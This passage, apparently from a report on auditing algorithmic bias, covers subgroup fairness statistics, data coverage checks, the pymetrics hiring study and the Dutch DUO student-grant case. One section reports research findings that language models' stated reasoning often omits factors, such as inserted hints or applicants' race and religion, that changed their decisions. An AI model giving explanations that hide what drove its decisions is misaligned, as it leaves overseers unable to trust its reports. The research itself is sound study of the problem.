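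Bias in a representation is therefore a reason to test the decisions, especially in a prompted system, but a poor substitute for testing them. A representation can also look fair and still support an unfair rule. In the store-credit example, minority customers and the others have the same averages in both columns, so comparing averages would reveal no bias, even though the rule gives credit to 10% of one group and 90% of the other.

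## Why unanticipated patterns are hard to audit

An auditor who tests a system's decisions has to know which decisions were wrong, which groups to compare and how people will use the system. The auditor may know none of these things when nobody anticipated the pattern.

### No correct answers to compare with

An anomaly detector's output shows how often it flags each group, but not how many of those flags are false alarms. Suppose a bank's detector flags 100 of the 1,000 customers in group A and 50 of the 1,000 in group B. If 90 of the flagged customers in A and 10 of those in B had committed fraud, B had 40 false alarms and A had only 10, even though A was flagged twice as often. Investigating the flagged customers would reveal the false alarms but not the fraud that the detector missed. To estimate how much it missed, the bank would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged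 customers.

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, records they set aside before training. These records come from the same source as the training data and have the same skew. If a letting company used the credit file to refuse everyone from district D, held-out records would suggest that about 47% of the people it refused had no unpaid bill, when the true figure in the town is 90%.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) proved that a large enough sample gives a reliable measure of unfairness for every subgroup in a well-defined class. But their proof assumes a random sample from the population of interest, so it does not cover skewed samples.

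### Tens of thousands of subgroups

Checking one attribute at a time can miss a disadvantage that affects only people with a certain combination of attributes. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes a case in which five Black women sued General Motors over a seniority system that worked against Black women hired after 1970. The evidence revealed no discrimination against women as a whole, and the court did not let them sue specifically as Black women. The judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

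The number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. A subgroup can be defined by a yes, a no or either answer on each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible subgroups, including the one that contains everyone. Twenty attributes give about 3.5 billion.

Many of these subgroups have too few members to measure. To estimate a rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, an auditor needs at most

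n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385 people

A random sample needs about 38,500 people to include 385 from a group that makes up 1% of the population. If ten attributes each split the population evenly and independently, a subgroup defined by all ten contains one person in 1,024, and the sample would need about 394,000 people to include 385 of them. An auditor who knows who belongs to a group can sample its members directly, but can't do this for a group nobody has thought of.

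*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that estimates for individual groups become meaningless as the groups get smaller and more numerous. Suppose an auditor compares 100 groups of 40 people, and the system accepts each person with a probability of 50%, regardless of group. By chance alone, the lowest acceptance rate among the groups will typically be about 30% and the highest about 70%. If the auditor looked only at the group with the lowest rate, a system that treats every group the same would seem very unfair.

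### False alarms from many tests

Auditors usually call a gap statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Testing all 59,048 subgroups this way would flag about 2,950 on average, even if the system treated every one fairly. With only 20 separate groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 59,048 tests, a gap has to be about two and a half times as large as before to count as significant, so the auditor will miss many real but moderate gaps.

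The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group, which is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least that large, and sorts the m values from smallest to largest. The procedure then flags the first k groups, where k is the largest number for which

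k-th p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / m

With five groups and p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags three groups. Bonferroni would flag only the first.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) shows that with large samples this method works when groups don't overlap, and also when they do if the outcome is yes-or-no. For an unlimited collection of groups, it recommends splitting the data, choosing the groups on one part and testing for unfairness on the other. Otherwise almost any system would fail because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, someone could define a group as everyone the system got wrong, and every imperfect system is unfair to that group.

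### The difficulty of finding the worst-treated subgroup

Even with unlimited data, an auditor might not have enough computing time to find a badly treated subgroup. Kearns and colleagues measure the unfairness to a subgroup as

subgroup's share of the population × |subgroup's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate|

Suppose a company accepts half of all applicants, but only 30% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of them. The unfairness is the subgroup's share of applicants times the gap in acceptance rates, or 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Predicting that the company rejects everyone in the subgroup and accepts everyone else would be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Any badly treated subgroup therefore gives a rule that predicts the company's decisions better than chance.

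The researchers proved that finding such subgroups is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning. This means finding a rule of a given type that does somewhat better than guessing, even if no rule of that type is perfect. Computer scientists believe that no program can do this efficiently on every dataset, even for rules that only combine yes-or-no attributes. With 40 such attributes, checking every subgroup at a rate of a million per second would take nearly 400,000 years, and the result implies that no faster method is certain to work.

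Real data may be easier to audit than the worst case, so Hsu and colleagues studied features that follow a normal distribution. They defined groups by a weighted score, such as everyone whose age plus twice their number of late payments exceeds some limit. If a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as experts believe, no efficient method is guaranteed to find a badly treated group of this kind, or even to detect that one exists. Hsu and colleagues did find an efficient method, at any fixed level of precision, for cases where the limit splits the population in half. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) showed that efficient methods have limited precision even in this simpler case.

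Audits can still be useful despite these results. An auditor with a short list of groups can check each one. A search without guarantees can also work in practice. For example, Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search for unfairness across groups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on crime. If a search finds a badly treated group, the auditor can confirm the finding on fresh data. But if it finds nothing, such a group may still exist, so the auditor can't use the search to certify that the system is fair.

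Their measure also gives little weight to small groups. If the company rejected everyone in a group that made up 1% of applicants, the unfairness would be 0.005, the same as for a one-point gap affecting half of all applicants.

### Models without a fixed use

A tenant score has one purpose, but people use language models for many tasks their developers did not plan. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard bias tests predict how models behave in realistic tasks. They gave seven models three standard tests of whether they link occupations with men or women, and also had them write bedtime stories, descriptions of a product's typical users and exercises for people learning English.

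The model that looked least biased on the standard tests was also the least biased in the realistic tasks no more often than expected by chance. Results from the three realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated, so even a realistic test may be a poor predictor of bias in a different use. The study included only seven models, too few to rule out a weak relationship, and covered only one type of bias.

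Small changes to a single task can also affect how much a model discriminates. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to choose job candidates for interview and told them not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the models chose Black and White candidates at similar rates. When the researchers added a description of Meta and its culture, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates.

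Three commercial models also developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the instructions limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who tested only one of these versions could have reached the wrong conclusion about the others.

### A hiring tool that looked fair on average

A system can pass an audit of its overall results while disadvantaging people who apply for particular jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

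| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio of rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.6 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.0 |

This example comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from 2018 to 2022. All the applicants played online games designed by one company, pymetrics, to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, and used it to recommend or reject applicants.

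The researchers applied the US four-fifths rule, which flags a group if its recommendation rate is less than 80% of the most-recommended group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so it passed. In an earlier analysis, pymetrics researchers had also pooled the positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

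Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The table shows how many positions they flagged, before and after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Group | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
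| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction removed most of the flags for Hispanic applicants but less than half of those for Black applicants. The positions that remained flagged received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's summary and the news report by Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, give the 25.9% figure as a share of applicants rather than applications.

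The real pattern also seems less symmetrical than the warehouse example. The tool rarely disadvantaged White applicants enough to be flagged, so averaging probably hid large gaps at some positions mainly by combining them with small gaps at others.

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so the researchers think they underestimated the total disadvantage. They also had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they could compare recommendation rates but not error rates. They don't yet know why the tools are biased (Stanford University, 2026). A skewed sample of current employees is one possible cause, but the study didn't test it. The tools were supervised models, but averaging can hide gaps in the same way when a company uses clusters or anomaly scores.

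Testing each position separately can miss harm to people who share no obvious attribute. Among people who applied to ten positions, the tool rejected 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so a result that counted against someone at one employer could do so again at the next.

### A model's stated reasons

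An auditor who reads a language model's explanations of its decisions may still miss unexpected factors, because an explanation may leave out something that changed the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted a suggested answer into a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

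The same problem appears in hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. Neither attribute appeared as a factor in the model's reasoning for any of them.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that affected seven models' hiring, loan and university admissions decisions but were missing from the models' explanations. In one test, they changed a sentence about religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision changed. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often, sometimes to call them irrelevant. Whether an explanation mentions a factor is therefore weak evidence of whether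 that factor affected the decision.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may leave more or less out of their explanations. Changing one detail and checking whether the decision changes gives better evidence than reading the explanation, but someone has to think of the detail first.

### When simple checks are enough

Simple checks on known groups still catch much of the harm. Comparing Black and White patients was enough to reveal the bias in the health-care algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need. Of the 26 factors in the main results of Arcuschin and colleagues, 23 concerned gender, ethnicity or religion, although several tested the same bias in different ways. The other three were Spanish ability, English proficiency and a formal writing style. However, a language model proposed the factors to test and may have proposed mostly familiar ones, so these counts don't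 measure how common unforeseen biases are.

A check on a known group works best when the harm affects a large part of it. Suppose a company accepts 50% of men and 50% of women who don't work nights, but refuses all women who do. If night workers make up half of the women, women's overall acceptance rate is 25%, and a comparison with men reveals the problem. If they make up 5%, the overall rate is 47.5%, which is 95% of the men's rate and easily passes the four-fifths rule.

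Checking one attribute at a time also works better when disadvantages add up. If a system lowers the acceptance rate by 10 percentage points for women and by another 10 for Black people, separate checks on sex and race will each show a gap. They can show no gap if the effect of one attribute reverses depending on another, as in the store-credit example. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites work by Molina and Loiseau that uses results for single attributes to calculate limits on the unfairness to groups defined by combinations of attributes.

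The auditor also needs a sample that represents the target population and needs to know who belongs to each group. Legal limits on collecting sensitive data can prevent the auditor from learning group membership. The auditor should compare groups separately for each job or other decision, because pooling decisions can hide a gap even for a group the auditor knew to check.

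## Checking the data before training

An auditor can find some of these problems before training, while the data is still easy to change. The available checks compare the sample with the population, look for missing combinations of traits, and test for spurious features. Most of them work only on recorded attributes.

### Comparing the sample with the population

Suppose a city plans its services with a sample of 2,000 residents. One group makes up 15% of the city but only 9% of the sample, which therefore has 180 of its members instead of about 300. In random samples of this size, the group's share would have a standard error of

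√(0.15 × 0.85 / 2,000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

The shortfall of 6 points is about 7.5 standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain it. In a sample of 2 million, a shortfall of just 0.1 points would be about four standard errors, so the auditor should consider the size of a gap as well as its statistical significance.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) makes this kind of comparison with US labour statistics for 2024. White people made up 44.3% of one dataset, compared with 58.9% in the labour statistics. Whether this gap is a fault depends on the dataset's purpose, since a dataset for testing bias may need extra records from minorities.

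The comparison requires a good estimate of the target population, as *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out. A bank's target population, for example, is its future applicants, who may be quite different from the city residents described in a census.

### Gaps that the totals hide

Suppose half of the city's adults are women, and 20% of each sex are over 65. The city draws a new sample of 2,000:

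| | Women in the sample | Men in the sample | Expected number of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 or under | 1,000 | 600 | 800 |
| Over 65 | 0 | 400 | 200 |

The sample has the right share of women (50%) and of people over 65 (20%), but no women over 65. An auditor who checked sex and age separately would find nothing wrong.

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) compares every subgroup's share of the sample with its share of the reference data and reports the largest gap. Here the largest gap is 10 percentage points. The paper proves that the number of records needed grows roughly in line with the number of attributes, even though the number of subgroups grows exponentially. By its formula, ten yes-or-no attributes require about 78,000 records from each source to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the true largest gap is at most 5 points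 above the measured one. Twenty attributes require about 142,000. In tests on US census data with up to 5 billion possible subgroups, the paper's program almost always found the largest gap within ten minutes.

This measure gives little weight to small groups. If a group that makes up 0.5% of the city is completely absent from the data, the gap is only half a percentage point.

### Coverage analysis

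Coverage analysis is better suited to small groups because it counts records rather than comparing shares. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) calls a combination of traits uncovered if fewer than a chosen number of records match it. The researchers' program lists only the most general uncovered combinations. In the city's sample, it would list "women over 65" but not "widowed women over 65", which must also be uncovered. The researchers suggest a minimum of about 30 records, while *Chameleon* (2024) uses 50 as an example.

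A test of the method on COMPAS data covered 6,889 defendants and used their sex, age group, race and marital status. Each trait on its own appeared in at least 10 records, the minimum set for the test, but 65 combinations of traits did not, and 19 of those involved only two traits. The data included just two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times. A model trained on this data might predict that all widowed Hispanic people are likely to reoffend.

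The researchers then trained a classifier to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and it was right for 76% of them overall. When they removed all Hispanic women from the training data, it was right for fewer than half of the 20 Hispanic women in the test set. Its accuracy for this group improved as they put other Hispanic women back into the training data, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%. The improvement slowed at around 40 records, but each woman in the test set changes the group's accuracy by 5 percentage points, so this is weak evidence for any exact minimum number of records.

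For coverage analysis, a person must choose the attributes and discard impossible combinations, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. Images must also be labeled first. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023) uses crowd workers to label them, but a classifier can do this more cheaply, as in the LAION-400M audit.

The method can't detect uneven selection if enough records remain. In the credit file described earlier, the smallest of the four combinations of district and unpaid bill has 180 records, so the file would easily pass a minimum of 30 despite the false link between district D and unpaid bills.

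### Asking a classifier to tell the sample from the population

A two-sample classifier test can detect that kind of distortion. The auditor mixes the sample with an equal number of reference records, labels each record by its source and trains a classifier to predict the label. If the classifier is right about 50% of the time on records not used in training, it can't distinguish the two sources. Němeček and colleagues' search is similar, because the subgroup with the largest gap is also the single combination of traits that best predicts a record's source.

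For the city's sample, the best classifier would guess "reference" for women over 65 and men aged 65 or under, and "sample" for everyone else. It would be right 60% of the time. With 1,000 test records, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the auditor would notice the bias. For the credit file, the best classifier would be right about 57% of the time.

The auditor needs a classifier that can use combinations of features. Logistic regression would score 50% on the city's sample because neither sex nor age is informative on its own.

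The test also needs individual reference records with the same columns, recorded in the same way. If the census office writes dates differently from the city, the classifier could score 100% without finding any difference between the people. If the reference data has no column for unpaid bills, the test can show that the credit file has too few people from D, but not that they were selected unevenly. The test can also miss small groups. If a group that makes up 1% of the population is absent from the sample, the best possible accuracy rises only to 50.5%, which is too close to guessing to detect with 1,000 test records.

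### The Johns Hopkins and FDA tool

None of these checks shows whether a feature such as the type of camera could mislead a model. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026) describes a tool for this purpose from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. In the article's example, a cancer clinic and a general clinic take skin pictures with different cameras, so a model could learn to treat the camera as a sign of cancer.

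The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. In the preprint, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues describe the tool, G-AUDIT, which gives each recorded attribute two scores. The first is utility, which measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the attribute. Suppose each clinic supplied half of the pictures, and 80% of the cancer clinic's pictures and 20% of the general clinic's show cancer. The uncertainty is 1 bit without knowing the camera type and 0.72 bits when we know it, so the utility is 0.28 bits. The researchers also adjust the score for chance agreement.

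The second score is detectability, or how well a model can predict the attribute from the picture itself. A camera that leaves no trace in the picture can't bias a model, even if its utility is high. Where the illness affects the picture, the researchers train separate models for patients with and without it. Otherwise a model could predict the clinic just by recognising cancer.

They tested G-AUDIT on three datasets. For 25,331 skin pictures labelled malignant or benign, the scores were:

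| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's original dimensions probably indicate which camera or clinic it came from. A network could still infer those dimensions after the researchers had resized every image to the same size. An audit limited to patients' characteristics would have missed the three attributes with the highest scores.

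The second dataset had 5,201 extracts from health records, labelled for language that stigmatises patients. In two of the three tasks, medical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. But a model that relies on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

The third dataset covered 34,386 intensive-care patients, and the label was whether they died. Many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a measurement, such as temperature, was missing. The more detectable G-AUDIT found an attribute to be, the better the researchers could generally recover it from a trained model, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.92.

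To estimate the possible damage, the researchers planted an artificial clue in the data, trained a model and reversed the clue's meaning in the test data. For clues about as useful as the riskiest real attributes, the model's AUC fell by about 0.2. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. This is a worst case, because the planted clue was perfectly detectable and real clues rarely reverse completely.

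G-AUDIT has no fixed threshold for an unacceptable score, and an expert must decide whether an attribute is a legitimate clue, as age may be for skin cancer. G-AUDIT can test only recorded attributes. ICT&health mentions that one clinic often put rulers in its pictures, but the preprint's attributes for the skin data did not include rulers. A utility of zero for skin colour also does not show that the dataset has enough pictures of dark skin.

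Calculating utility also requires a task label, which the developer of a general-purpose image model doesn't have. The developer can still use detectability to check whether a model could learn to recognise the source of a picture, as PubMedCLIP did with X-rays. Anyone who later builds a system for a specific task can calculate the utility for that task.

### Datasheets

A datasheet is a document that records how a dataset was made, including who gathered it and how people came to be included, and what the dataset is suitable for. It can reveal problems that are not visible in the data. If the credit agency's datasheet explained that people with no unpaid bills enter the file only when they apply for a loan, a reader could suspect a false link even without reference data.

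Datasheets help only if people fill them in, and basic information is often missing. According to Carey's *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias*, a study of 23 public chest X-ray datasets found that only 17% of participants reported race or ethnicity. Four of 23 is also 17%, so the figure may refer to datasets rather than people. The figure is evidence of gaps in the records, but it doesn't show whether developers read or act on the documentation they have.

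Ceccon and colleagues note that most of the prominent documentation methods are qualitative, and propose adding three numbers. The first is the difference between the groups' shares of the data. The second measures proxies by how well the other columns predict the protected attribute. The third is how much better a model separates good from bad outcomes in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. In the American income data, the other columns predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93. When the researchers made the labels unfair to one group, the harm tended to be greatest in datasets with strong proxies. The third number requires labels, so an unsupervised project could report only the first two.

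### Collecting, copying or generating records

Collecting new data is the only repair that adds real information about people missing from the data. One person can fill several gaps, so each gap need not be filled separately. For the COMPAS data, Asudeh and colleagues' program listed five kinds of people to look for, such as widowed Hispanic people aged 20 to 40. Enough records of each kind would cover every plausible pair of traits.

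A cheaper option is resampling, in which the analyst copies records from a small group or deletes records from a large one. Suppose the city's sample had five women over 65, one of whom had an unpaid bill. Including each woman's record 40 times would give 200 records and make the 20% rate of unpaid bills look precise, but the evidence would still come from five people. If copies of one woman's record ended up in both the training data and the test data, the test would also make the model look better than it is.

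Synthetic records are records generated by a program. SMOTE, a common method, creates a record partway between two similar existing ones, so it can't create records of women over 65 if the sample has none. *Chameleon* instead uses large pre-trained models to generate examples of missing combinations of attributes, but these models may also add stereotypes from their own training data. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) proposes involving experts in the field when generating records. In its example, a medical dataset has 150 patients with a moderate illness and needs at least 200. A doctor could reject invented patients whose symptoms make no sense, but would find it harder to judge whether 50 plausible patients are typical.

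### When balancing helps

Balancing the groups can help if the harm comes from a group's small share of the data. In the earlier meat and fish example, copying enough of group B's records would make PCA keep fish spending instead of meat spending, but some of the harm would then move to group A.

Balancing a dataset by the wrong category may not reduce its bias. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) examined image datasets in which some visual features were much rarer in some classes than in others. Resampling to give every class the same number of images left this pattern almost unchanged. Similarly, duplicating randomly chosen women from the city's sample would not add any women over 65.

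Adding records can also do harm if they are faulty. Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of a disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones in the training data. In six of eight comparisons, leaving the group out altogether then produced a smaller average gap between groups than including all of its records. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so the result is weaker evidence that leaving people out is safer than it is that faulty records can cancel the benefit of including them.

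Zhioua and colleagues found that adding women at random widened the gap in the Dutch census data. They also tested two methods for making training fairer, one that gave records different weights and one that added a fairness requirement to the training. Analysts would most want to use these methods when the training data are small or unbalanced, but both worked less well under those conditions.

A group's share of the data can be a poor guide to how a model treats that group. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) tested programs that detect computer-generated faces and found no strong correlation between their bias on a facial attribute and the share of pictures with that attribute. The researchers used synthetic faces to test combinations of attributes that would be impractical to collect in real photographs. When they used only a small part of this set of faces, their estimates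 of bias became unreliable, probably because some combinations were missing. An auditor should therefore check the coverage of the test data as well as the training data.

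## Searching a trained model for disadvantaged groups that nobody named

Checks on the training data can't show how the finished system will treat people. An auditor can compare the system's decisions for men and women or for different ethnic groups, but can't check every subgroup, because even twenty yes-or-no attributes define billions of them. A label-free audit uses unsupervised learning a second time, on the system's decisions or errors, to look for groups of similar people whom the system treats unusually badly.

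### Bias-aware clustering

For bias-aware clustering, the auditor needs a table of people's features and a measure of how the system treated each person, such as whether it refused them. The program then takes these steps:

1. It puts everyone in one cluster.
2. It picks the cluster in which treatment varies most and splits it in two with k-means.
3. It keeps the split only if both new clusters have a minimum number of members.
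4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no allowed split remains.

For a yes-or-no measure, the variation is the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p, the share of the cluster that the system refused, is 50%.

Suppose a letting company refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants. The first split might give two clusters of 500, with refusal rates of 5% and 35%. The standard deviation of the refusals is 0.22 in the first cluster and 0.48 in the second, so the program splits the second cluster next, perhaps into two clusters of 250 with rates of 10% and 60%. If the minimum cluster size is 200, it can't split either of these. The auditor then looks at what the people in the 60% cluster have in common.

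The refusals determine which cluster the program splits, but k-means places the dividing line using the features alone. If the company refused only women over 65, and applicants differed much more in income and district than in age and sex, the program might keep dividing them by income. The refused women would then be spread across several clusters, none of which would have a refusal rate much higher than the rest.

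### Testing the clusters on held-out people

A program that searches for large gaps will usually find some by chance. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) therefore added a statistical test to the clustering method that other researchers had devised in 2021 for recommendation systems. They set aside 20% of the people before clustering, then assigned each of them to the cluster with the nearest centre. They compared the treatment of each cluster's held-out members with that of all other held-out people, and applied the Bonferroni correction because they tested several clusters.

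They used simulated data on 1,000 people in five groups to show why both precautions matter. When all five groups got the same treatment, the clusters still differed substantially among the people used to form them, but the differences disappeared among held-out people. False alarms occurred in far more than 5% of simulations without the Bonferroni correction. The correction kept the rate within 5% but made the test miss more of the real gaps.

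A model trained on purely random outcomes will pick up accidental patterns, so its predictions will differ between clusters even for people held out of training. To check for this, the auditor can shuffle the outcomes among people many times, retrain the model each time, and measure how large a gap between clusters arises by chance. But a refusal does the same harm if it comes from an accidental pattern, so an auditor who cares mainly about how people are treated may prefer to compare the predictions without this check.

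### The Dutch student-grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, gave students risk scores to help decide whose homes to inspect. Students who lived away from their parents could get a grant, and DUO wanted to catch those who had only pretended to move out. The score came from a hand-written rule, not a model trained on data, so this case can test the audit method but isn't an example of sampling bias. The rule was

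score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The adjustment depended on discrepancies in the student's registered age. Without an adjustment, a 23-year-old living 3 km from her parents had 55 points. Her score was 66 if she was on one of the most basic vocational courses, which had a factor of 1.2, and 44 if she was at university, which had a factor of 0.8. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

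Holstege and colleagues applied bias-aware clustering to the 214,599 students who had received a score in 2014. The features were type of education, age and distance from parents, and the measure was whether DUO rated the student high risk. The program found three clusters.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Rated high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
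| Estimated share with a non-European migration background | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Typical members | University students living far from their parents | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students living near their parents |

The gaps were almost the same among held-out students. In data for 2019, the program found two clusters, with 17% and 46% rated high risk. The researchers had no information on any individual's background, so they estimated the shares in the table from official figures for each combination of education, age and distance.

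This was an easy test. The researchers already knew the answer because Algorithm Audit, an organisation several of them belong to, had found it in an earlier audit using figures on students' origins from Statistics Netherlands. The clustering also used the same three features as DUO's rule, so it largely reconstructed the rule from the rule's results. Anyone who read the rule could have seen that vocational students living near their parents got high scores.

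The third cluster also identifies the affected students only roughly. Going by the table's figures, it contained only about 35% of the students with a non-European background, and 59% of its members had no such background.

### What followed for DUO and the students

Journalists, rather than a label-free audit, uncovered the problem. The education minister told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that DUO had stopped using the risk model after the journalists' reports in June 2023. An outside inquiry followed, and in 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination. The Dutch technology news site Computable reported that the data protection authority found no objective justification for the rule's criteria.

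The rule may not have been the only cause. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others even when both had a low risk score, which an audit of the scores alone would have missed.

The government decided to reverse all the penalties and began repayments in September 2025. In Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter to parliament, the minister also accepted that the state was liable for damages. The state will offer €2,000 plus interest to about 10,000 students whom DUO had penalised, and €500 to about 12,000 whom inspectors had only visited. Students who had cheated can receive the money too, because DUO obtained its evidence unlawfully. The ministry expects the compensation scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to end in 2030.

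Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a state commission advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling altogether. The government could instead check people at random or check everyone.

### The split that PCA serves worst

*Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* searches for groups that dimension reduction represents badly. It looks for the split of a dataset into groups A and B that gives the largest value of

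gap = |average excess error of A − average excess error of B|

As in Fair PCA, excess error is the extra error that comes from sharing a projection. The program starts with two random groups, tests moving each person to the other group, and keeps every move that widens the gap in excess error.

The main test used records of 2,000 university students from a dataset on dropout, with 36 columns that PCA reduced to nine dimensions. The program split the students into groups of 1,258 and 742, with scores of 0.06 and 5.46. The groups differed most in whether students attended by day or in the evening, followed by their course, how high they had ranked it when applying, and gender. They barely differed in nationality or parents' occupations. Applying Fair PCA to the two groups reduced the gap between their scores from 5.40 to 0.29.

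There are good reasons to doubt this result. The researchers didn't test the split on held-out students, and a program that maximises a gap will find one in almost any data. They also ran the search 30 times from different starting points, and the resulting groups typically had an overlap of about 0.55, where 1 means identical. Two unrelated splits with groups of these sizes would overlap by about 0.46, so the program was finding substantially different groups each time.

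The score may not measure excess error either. The paper defines it as excess error, but the formula in the search procedure measures how far a group's restored records move when the group gets its own projection. Suppose a group's variance is 4 in meat spending and 4.1 in fish spending. A shared projection that keeps only meat gives the group an error of 4.1, while its own projection would keep only fish and give an error of 4. The excess error is 0.1, but the formula gives 8.1 because one projection restores only meat spending and the other restores only fish spending.

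This would explain why Fair PCA seemed to reduce the error for both day and evening students without using more dimensions, which should be impossible. Ordinary PCA already has the lowest possible total error, so no other projection of the same size can reduce the error for both groups. The study therefore gives an auditor a reason to look at attendance and courses, but it is weak evidence that PCA represented any group badly.

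### Slice discovery

If the auditor knows the correct answers, a program can search for similar cases that a model gets wrong in the same way. Researchers call such a group a slice. In Domino, a method from 2022 that much of the later work builds on, a general model such as CLIP first turns every test picture into a representation. The program then looks for clusters whose members have similar representations, the same correct label and the same prediction. For a picture with representation u, correct label y and prediction ŷ, the fit with slice S is

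P(S) × P(u | S) × [P(y | S) × P(ŷ | S)]^γ

A larger γ gives more weight to the labels and predictions and less to appearance. One slice might contain blond men whom the model misclassified as women.

Researchers usually test these methods on failures they already know about. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) matched each known failure with the slice that fitted it best. They then counted how many of the ten pictures that belonged most clearly to that slice showed the failure. The table gives the average percentages for one type of model.

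| Pictures | Known failures | K-means | Domino | CB-SLICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 9% | 62% | 83% |
| Celebrities | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 12% | 64% | 84% |
| Pets | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 15% | 86% | 91% |
| Pairs of digits | Two kinds of pair that were rare in training | 8% | 41% | 100% |

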